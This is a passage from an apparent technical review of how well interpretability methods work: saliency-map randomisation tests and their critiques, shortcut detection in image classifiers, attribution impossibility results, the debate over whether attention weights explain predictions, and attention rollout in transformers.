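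Convolution can also bring out edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3×3 filter, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. They suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

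Guided Backpropagation has a stronger tendency to redraw the image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) derives this mathematically. Suppose a patch has two pixels, (1, 0), and many filters each have two random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A ReLU is active only if its filter's first weight is positive. Among those filters, the first weight averages about 0.8 and the second 0, so the average active filter is (0.8, 0), a dimmer copy of the patch.

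The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by the gradient that arrives from above. In a random network, these gradients are positive and negative equally often, so in the plain gradient the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative gradients, so the remaining filters all have positive multipliers and add up to a copy of the image patch. Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, the whole map approximates the input image whichever class the engineer asks about. For 3×3 colour filters, about a thousand are enough for a close approximation.

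The proof applies only to random networks, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental. In VGG-16, an image classifier, the Guided Backpropagation map of a tabby cat was almost the same for the winning class as for randomly chosen classes, while the plain gradient changed a lot.

### Two objections to the test

A trained and a random network might have similar maps because both maps are right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a random network responds to the digit, as a trained network should. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often have a single centred object. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both the trained network and the images used to test the map.

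To separate the two effects, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what it sees. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The Guided Backpropagation map highlighted both photographs when the network was random, but correctly highlighted only the espresso after training. The method gave similarly good results when they added shapes to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape.

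So Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, and Adebayo and colleagues' result doesn't rule it out for every task. But the new evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, and the tasks are artificial. Debugging an ordinary photograph classifier is much closer to the original experiments, in which the maps looked nearly the same for a trained network and a randomised one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the test's scoring and to the order in which it randomises layers. They first replaced the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, and recorded how far the network's score fell. The regions ranked highest by Guided Backpropagation, and by several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the score backwards through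 the layers, mattered more than those ranked highest by the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This contradicts the randomisation test, in which Guided Backpropagation and LRP do poorly.

Part of their explanation is that noisy maps score well on the test. A map of random noise is uncorrelated with any other map, so its similarity before and after randomisation is close to 0, the best possible score. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

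Randomising from the top also leaves much of the computation in place for most of the test. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Large activations tend to stay influential too. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for two groups of activations feeding into a neuron with random weights. If the groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large and their total contribution is positive, the other group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more.

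Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, much as a transformer's residual stream does. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. The network's behaviour had barely changed, so a saliency map that changed completely would have been wrong.

These arguments are convincing for partly randomised networks, but they explain less about fully randomised ones. Blurring removes edges, so the blurring experiment may favour any method that finds edges, whether or not the method depends on the network. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that different ways of hiding a region give different results. Several of them helped to invent LRP, one of the methods that had done badly on the randomisation test.

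Their practical advice is to use randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, and never to rank methods that pass. A pass means little more than that. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and drew the resulting noise would pass easily and explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can't support that conclusion by itself.

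### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places where the signal apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many places at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem on a larger scale, and cites the saliency maps of random networks as one of several examples.

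The paper's demonstration runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights, and averages the activations over all tokens. It then splits each layer's activations into principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and tests whether each one correlates with the review being positive. Some correlations pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but about one test in 20 will do so by chance, and correcting for the number of tests would probably leave none of them significant.

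A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe trained on the random network's activations predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than guessing. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so the probe can learn to pick out the vector for "dreadful". The information came from the text, and the random layers preserved enough of it for the probe to use.

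The paper separates four kinds of failure, which call for different remedies:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, the data or an omitted correction | Chance correlations in the random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly | Separate scores for pixels that only matter in combination |
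| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two components that can each produce the output alone |
| Mismatch of measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and reports another | A probe can read sentiment, so the network is said to use it |

Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error. The paper considers non-identifiability the most serious of the four because more data of the same kind doesn't fix it. In its example, two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting B leaves the output correct, so "A does it" fits perfectly, but so does "B does it". Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out B as the sole cause, and the same experiment on B rules out A as the sole cause. In a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which experiment will separate the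 candidate explanations.

To catch false discoveries, the paper proposes comparing every finding with the same analysis of randomised networks. The researcher picks a number T that measures how good the finding is, such as a probe's accuracy, computes it for the trained network and for B randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised copies, the trained network has to beat all of them to reach a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. The copies need no training, so the test is feasible even for large models.

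This changed the results of some standard experiments. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment that a probe on averaged activations is too crude to detect. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

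In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The randomised copies kept the trained token embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore added something, but comparing them only with guessing would have overstated how much, because the embeddings already held some of the information.

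What to randomise depends on the question. Randomising a single block tests whether the finding depends on that block, and a partly trained checkpoint can show when the finding appeared during training. The paper calls comparison with a randomised network a low bar, but also says that full randomisation leaves no "dead salmon" (false positives) by design. That claim is too strong, because a 5 per cent threshold still lets through up to one random network in 20.

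For saliency maps, the paper suggests letting T be the correlation between the attributions and the measured effects of changing the inputs. This is better than checking whether the map changes, because a map of pure noise would score about 0. But an accurate method describes a random network accurately too. In a linear model, gradients predict the effect of every change perfectly, whether the weights are trained or random, so T would be equally high in both cases and p would be 1. Comparing trained and random networks can show whether training produced the pattern a researcher found, but not whether the map is correct. To check that, an engineer needs a network whose important features are known in advance, for example because someone planted a shortcut in its training data.

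## Searching for hidden shortcuts with saliency maps

Attribution methods have exposed real shortcuts, such as an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that researchers often knew or suspected the shortcut in advance in such cases. An engineer checking a network before release may not have a particular shortcut in mind, and so has to notice something odd in the maps.

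### Four planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports experiments in which researchers planted faults. To create a shortcut, they pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished sky from bamboo 97 per cent of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Of 15 attribution methods, 13 produced maps that resembled a mask of the background, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70.

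The maps did not help identify wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the training labels and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network that had seen the correct label. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99, so they looked much the same.

Maps could also look normal when the network received the wrong kind of input. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its plain-gradient maps looked like those of a network trained on clothing (structural similarity, or SSIM, of 0.70), although the pixel rankings in the two sets of maps were unrelated (rank correlation 0.001). Tests of the fourth fault, accidentally re-initialised weights, confirmed the results of the earlier randomisation tests.

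The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network for sale. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one with a background shortcut. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers said the shortcut network's maps didn't highlight what they had expected, but some recommended it anyway.

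The testers rejected the networks with the other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Checking predictions fails to expose a shortcut, because the network can be right on every test image that contains the cue. The testers also knew what the dogs should look like, whereas people who can't read an X-ray might rely more on the maps.

### With and without a warning

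Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slightly blurred background. For example, one network had to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, and the tag appeared only on those of children before puberty.

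To check that a network relied on the cue, they took images without it that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the fraction that switched to the class associated with it. If 180 of 200 X-rays switch when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. They treated networks that scored above 0.85 as relying on the shortcut, and networks that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class as not relying on one.

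The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. When an image contained the tag, maps from the shortcut networks resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, with an SSIM of 0.47 to 0.88. For the blur, the SSIM was only 0.13 to 0.35, even though the researchers knew where the blur was.

The maps also produced false positives. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

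Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from shortcut networks with maps from sound ones on images without the cue. They conclude that the maps give no reliable warning, but their similarity scores support this less clearly. In the tag experiments, the maps had an SSIM of only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backpropagation, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale. However, maps from two sound networks trained from different random seeds might also differ.

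A second user study, with 200 participants, provides firmer evidence. Only some participants got a warning about possible shortcuts. The study tested SmoothGrad maps and two other aids, TCAV and influence functions. In TCAV, a concept test, the user collects images of a cue, such as a tag, and measures whether moving the network's activations towards that cue raises the score for a class. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

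| Aid | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, SmoothGrad lowered their rating of a shortcut network from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. The ratings are noisy, though, since people who had a warning but no aid rated the shortcut network above the sound one.

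### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that people may overlook evidence of a shortcut in the maps. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on integrated-gradients maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested whether it could identify which of the remaining 60 used the cue.

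On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right at least 98 per cent of the time. It did almost as well on images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. A person sees nothing obvious in the maps for those images. On a set of flat shapes, its overall accuracy was between 72 and 83 per cent.

This result shows that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's saliency maps. But engineers can't use the classifier to find an unknown shortcut, because it learned from networks with the same planted cue, and anyone who could assemble that training set would already know the shortcut.

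Cardozo and colleagues also found that in a toy task, maps of pure noise got an SSIM score of 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, where a perfect map scores 1. The exact SSIM values in the 2022 study are therefore less trustworthy than its user ratings.

### Why an attribution can't predict the effect of a change

When a saliency map highlights a watermark, people usually want to know whether changing the watermark would change the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large family of attribution methods can't reliably determine this.

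Their theorem covers methods that are linear and, like integrated gradients, complete, so that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity concerns models that are a sum of separate functions, one per feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

In such a model, each feature must get the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, are complete and linear.

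The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values of the feature outside the range of changes the engineer is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the networks under consideration must be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way within that range and be piecewise linear outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

Suppose an engineer uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Let the specificity be the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and the sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each for the network on which the engineer's rule does worst. Then

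specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "falls" gives 0 and 1. No rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee anything better.

Three networks with a single input show why. Take

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

C(x) = 2x − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

with the input x = 1 and the baseline 0. All three output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 1. But raising x slightly above 1 raises A, lowers B and leaves C unchanged. If x were a loan applicant's income, the same attribution would be compatible with advice to earn more, earn less or not bother.

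The plain gradient at x = 1 is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so it does distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Deleting a watermark is too large a change for this result to apply.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary trained networks have the same problem, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They first studied random models of the form axⁿ − x. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50 per cent of the models. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, could do better on simple tabular data,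 but no method did better on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, and engineers seldom care about a single pixel.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas scoring whole groups can work. This matters for a hospital tag because the tag is a group of pixels.

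Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on many altered inputs. To find out whether a watermark matters, the engineer varies it and records the outputs. Adebayo and colleagues had done much the same to learn which networks used the shortcut, adding tags to X-rays and counting the predictions that changed.

Testing directly for a shortcut requires choosing what to change in the image. Nobody can try every combination of pixels, since a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs alone. A saliency map can still be useful for suggesting candidates.

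### Networks with rules set by hand

If a map of a trained network highlights something strange, either the method is wrong or the network has learned something strange. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network takes a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and detects one chemical pattern. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules, so the researchers knew which atoms a correct map should highlight.

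The result depended heavily on how a network turned its final activations into an answer. With one version of this last step, integrated gradients ranked every atom in the pattern above every other atom, in all the molecules tested, for 11 of the 14 patterns. With the other version, it did so for only one. Plain gradients failed with the first version because the output was saturated.

Even in the better version, integrated gradients sometimes credited an atom that had no effect on the answer. A smaller example shows how this can happen. Let

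f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₁x₂)

where each input is 1 if an atom is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is always equal to x₁, so x₂ never matters. But integrated gradients moves both inputs gradually from 0 to 1, through values that no molecule has. At a point α along this path, the sum is α + α², which reaches 1 at α ≈ 0.618. Until then, the gradient for x₂ is α, and adding it up gives x₂ an attribution of 0.618² / 2 ≈ 0.19. The first atom gets the other 0.81.

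Matuszek and colleagues used this weakness to build a second detector for one of the patterns. It gave the same answers as the first on real molecules, but redundant messages between neighbouring atoms caused integrated gradients to spread attribution well beyond the pattern. They warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods, because hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is in trained networks.

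### A shortcut that is missing from the test image

Even a correct map of a test image may not show what went wrong in training. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training images with sheep. The test images had no squares, and the network often misclassified the sheep in them as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. It couldn't highlight the square, which was only in the training images.

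Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training images instead. For the test image and each training image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to all the network's weights. They then took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

S = (g_test · g_train) / (‖g_test‖ ‖g_train‖)

A small training step on the training image should lower the loss on the test image if S is positive and raise it if S is negative. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, so a small step that lowers the loss on one image should also lower it on the other.

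The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels gives a saliency map of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and their saliency maps highlighted the squares.

To test these maps, Bacha and George kept the top-ranked 20 per cent of pixels in a training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average and took one training step. On average, the loss on the related test image fell by 0.078, but it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 per cent instead. In another experiment, they put a coloured patch in a growing share of dog pictures. As the network relied more on the patch, the maps of the training images concentrated more on it.

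The method needs access to the training data, and someone still has to recognise the patch as irrelevant, which is easy with a red square but harder with a blur. But the method can find a candidate shortcut from a single wrong prediction, without anyone guessing the cue first.

### Searching through learned concepts

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search for shortcuts without the training data, using only the finished network and a set of labelled images. For each class, they take the images the network assigns to it, cut them into patches and record the activations in a late layer. An algorithm then breaks these activations down into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts, such as "sea in the background".

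To find suspicious concepts, the method takes each misclassified image, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and moves the activations a step towards the correct answer. If the network misclassified a waterbird because it was on land, this step tends to add the sea concept. If it classified a landbird as a waterbird because of the sea, the step tends to remove that concept. A concept's score is the average of its net rate of addition in the first kind of error and its net rate of removal in the second. With rates of 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.65, which is above the method's threshold of 0.55.

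In a bird dataset with misleading backgrounds, concepts above the threshold consisted mostly of background. Suppressing these concepts during inference, without retraining, raised accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points on the group of images with the lowest accuracy.

The results were less clear for photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was gender. Suppressing the suspicious concepts raised the worst group's accuracy by up to 10.4 points, but those concepts had an average correlation with gender of only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the others. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network used misleading cues that don't match the gender label. The gain in accuracy supports this, but an engineer would still have to work out what those cues were.

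The search also depends on the network making errors, so there is nothing to analyse if every available image contains the shortcut and the network classifies them all correctly. The researchers chose the threshold using datasets whose shortcuts they knew, so it may need adjusting for other datasets.

### Testing a suspected cue

A saliency map is most useful when an engineer suspects a specific cue that is visible in the image. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the cue and drawing the map for the class that the cue predicts. If the suspected cue is a tag on X-rays of young children, the engineer would choose tagged X-rays and draw the map for the "pre-puberty" score, whichever class the network outputs.

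If the map highlights the tag, the engineer can paste the tag into other X-rays, erase it from tagged ones and count how many predictions change. The engineer should use this count, rather than the map, to judge whether the network relies on the tag, because maps also highlighted tags for networks that didn't rely on them. A network may react to any unfamiliar edit, so the engineer can also paste in an unrelated mark of the same size as a control. If the suspected shortcut is a blur, the engineer can test it by changing the image without making a map first.

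Pairs of images with and without the cue can also guide a repair. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) apply integrated gradients to the activations inside the network, with the image containing the cue as the baseline and its clean version as the input. The attributions in every layer add up to the same change in output, so the layers can be compared. They use these attributions to choose one layer, then edit its weights so that the image with the cue produces the activations of the clean one. This can work with a single cleaned image, but someone must first identify the cue to remove.

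## Attention weights in text classifiers

Engineers who suspect that a text model relies on the wrong words often look at its attention weights, because the network computes them during the forward pass anyway and each weight corresponds to a particular word. If a classifier labels a film review as negative and gives most of its attention to "waste", that word seems to explain the prediction. In 2019, three papers tested such explanations and disagreed about what a test would have to show.

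The classifiers in these papers are simpler than transformers. Most use an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a stored vector at each step. A bidirectional LSTM reads in both directions, so its vector for each word can hold information from the whole text. An attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

### Different weights, same prediction

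In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained bidirectional LSTMs on seven two-way classification tasks, using texts such as film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, and hospital discharge summaries. They also used two question-answering datasets and a set of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace expected a faithful attention map to agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient and the leave-one-out score. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is removed. They compared how these measures ranked words using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews from IMDb, the average τ between attention and gradients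 was 0.37, which means the rankings agreed on about 68 per cent of pairs. Unrelated rankings would agree on about 50 per cent.

Across all tasks, the average correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out scores. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed better with each other than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

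They then kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases.

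Suppose, for example, that the LSTM has spread the negative signal from "waste" to its neighbours, so that the vector at "waste" gives a score of −4 and the vector at "was" gives −3.9. With weights of 0.9 on "waste" and 0.1 on "was", the average is −3.99, which gives a probability of 0.018 that the review is positive. Swapping the weights reverses the attention map but barely changes the prediction, since the average becomes −3.91 and the probability 0.020.

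In some cases, changing the attention did change the prediction. This happened when the model classified a discharge summary as that of a diabetic patient, probably because a few words are decisive in such documents. Jain and Wallace concede that many irrelevant words could lower Kendall's τ by adding noise, and that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth.

### Erasing the most-attended items

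Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the attention weight of a word or sentence to zero instead of rearranging the weights. They then rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 and reran the last layer. Their models sorted questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings. Some models attended to all the words of a text at once, while others attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

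Erasing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random item, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. Attention was therefore somewhat informative, but the two effects were often almost the same size even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the models that attended to sentences, erasing the sentence with the highest weight left the predicted class unchanged in the vast majority of cases, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight.

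Redundancy could explain this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items from the top of the attention ranking down until the predicted class changed, and compared the result with other rankings. One of these ranked items by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight.

In all 16 tested models whose word or sentence vectors contained context, the gradient ranking changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Redundancy can't explain this difference, because both rankings were tested on the same texts. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often did slightly better still.

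The more context the vectors contained, the more words the researchers had to erase before the decision changed. In LSTM-like models that attended to hundreds of words, they often had to erase a large share of them. Far fewer were enough when each vector could only include information from two words on either side. With no context, the number dropped again, and attention ranked words about as well as gradients or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's result for separately processed words. When a vector contains context, its attention weight no longer corresponds to a single word.

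### Alternatives that a model can learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. The attention layer learned its weights together with the rest of the network, so weights chosen from outside don't describe anything the model would do. Jain and Wallace also had a lot of freedom in their search, because they chose new weights for each text separately. For an average IMDb review, they could vary 179 weights, one per word, while keeping only the model's output nearly constant. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide one explanation among several, so finding an alternative doesn't refute it.

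"Attention is not not Explanation" by Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One checks whether the model needs attention by fixing all the weights to be equal. On two sets of news texts, this lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets from the later tests. One of them, posts about hockey and baseball, had produced Jain and Wallace's weakest correlations, which are poor evidence against attention as an explanation if the model barely relies on it.

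To measure how much attention varies by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the model with eight random seeds. Attention changed surprisingly little for short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but it varied widely for records of patients without diabetes. It is therefore less remarkable that Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights for those records.

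The next test used a classifier that processes each word separately, with attention weights taken from another model, such as an LSTM. If the LSTM's weights pick out informative words, they should help this simpler classifier too.

The last test looks for alternative weights that a complete model can learn. They trained an adversary to match the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. For each text, the adversary's loss was

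TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b).

Here ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original model, and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. TVD measures how far apart the predictions are, KL measures how far apart the attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards the adversary for attention weights that differ from the original model's.

The table gives the F1 scores. The last three columns are for the word-by-word classifier with equal weights, with the LSTM's weights and with the adversary's weights.

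| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word, equal | Word-by-word, LSTM's | Word-by-word, adversary's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can learn very different attention and still make nearly the same predictions. On IMDb, one adversary's attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 and its F1 score was as good. Another adversary had an attention divergence of 0.615 and a prediction difference of 0.022. But these adversaries were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the older method put all the weight on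 one word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1.

The word-by-word classifier also performed poorly with the adversary's weights. On both sets of film reviews, it did worse with them than with equal weights. It did well with them only on the anaemia data, where the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original ones.

### Unique, faithful or plausible

Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. An attention map could be the only explanation of a prediction, a faithful one, or one that people find plausible, and the experiments provide different evidence about each claim.

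The alternative weights, whether found by search or by training, are evidence that an attention map is not a unique explanation, but an engineer rarely needs one. If a review contains both "waste" and "boring", a map that highlights either word may be useful. The example of "waste" and "was" is more worrying, because a reader would conclude that the model had reacted to "was", when that word's vector may only have carried information from elsewhere in the review.

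Serrano and Smith test faithfulness most directly, by erasing attention weights. They found that attention is a noisy guide to which vectors the decision depends on, even though their test is lenient because it ignores how those vectors relate to the words. Attention's correlations with gradients and leave-one-out scores are less direct evidence about faithfulness, since those measures have faults of their own. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones tests a precondition for faithfulness, because if equal weights work just as well, the learned weights can't explain much.

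The word-by-word classifier shows that the LSTM's attention gives high weight to words that are informative about the label. The LSTM itself may not have used those words, so the test is stronger evidence that attention is useful than that it is faithful. Nobody tested plausibility, which would have required asking people. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that neither their results nor Jain and Wallace's invalidate earlier work on plausible explanations.

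Later researchers have used arguments from both sides. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the point that an explanation need not be unique, but also removes the most-attended sentences from each legal case to check whether the predicted statutes change. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more basic objection by Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist.

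### Multiplying attention across layers

In transformers, as in LSTMs, the vector at each position mixes in information from other tokens, so by the last layer, attention to a position is no longer attention to the word there. Transformers also have many more attention layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights through these layers back to the input.

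Let A be the matrix of a layer's attention weights, averaged over heads, with one row for each receiving position. Rollout averages A with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual stream:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

The rollout is the product of these matrices, taken from the last layer down to the first. Each entry is a sum over all paths from an input token to a position in the final layer, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

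Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model needs "key" and should ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the prediction. Attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout. Attention in the first layer, where little mixing has happened, reached 0.69 without any multiplication. On a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for last-layer attention.

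Multiplying the weights can mislead because rollout ignores the value vectors. Take two tokens, A and B, and two layers in which both positions give a weight of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. Adding the residual stream gives the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6). Multiplying this matrix by itself gives

(0.85, 0.15) and (0.60, 0.40).

Rollout therefore attributes 60 per cent of the final vector at B's position to A. But if the value vectors at A's position are zero in both layers, no content has moved from A to B. BERT's separator token comes close to this case because it receives large attention weights but has short value vectors.

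Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream, but the attention output may have a much larger or smaller norm than the vector it is added to. Because attention weights are never negative, rollout can't show that a word lowered a score. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which builds on the method, cautions that "information flow" in its results means flow according to rollout, not how the model's internal vectors change.

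Rollout doesn't depend on the output either, so it gives the same map whichever class scores highest (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text and found that, for images, it strongly highlighted the last two patches, possibly because of the mask that hides later positions. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that such a mask would bias rollout, but towards the earliest tokens.

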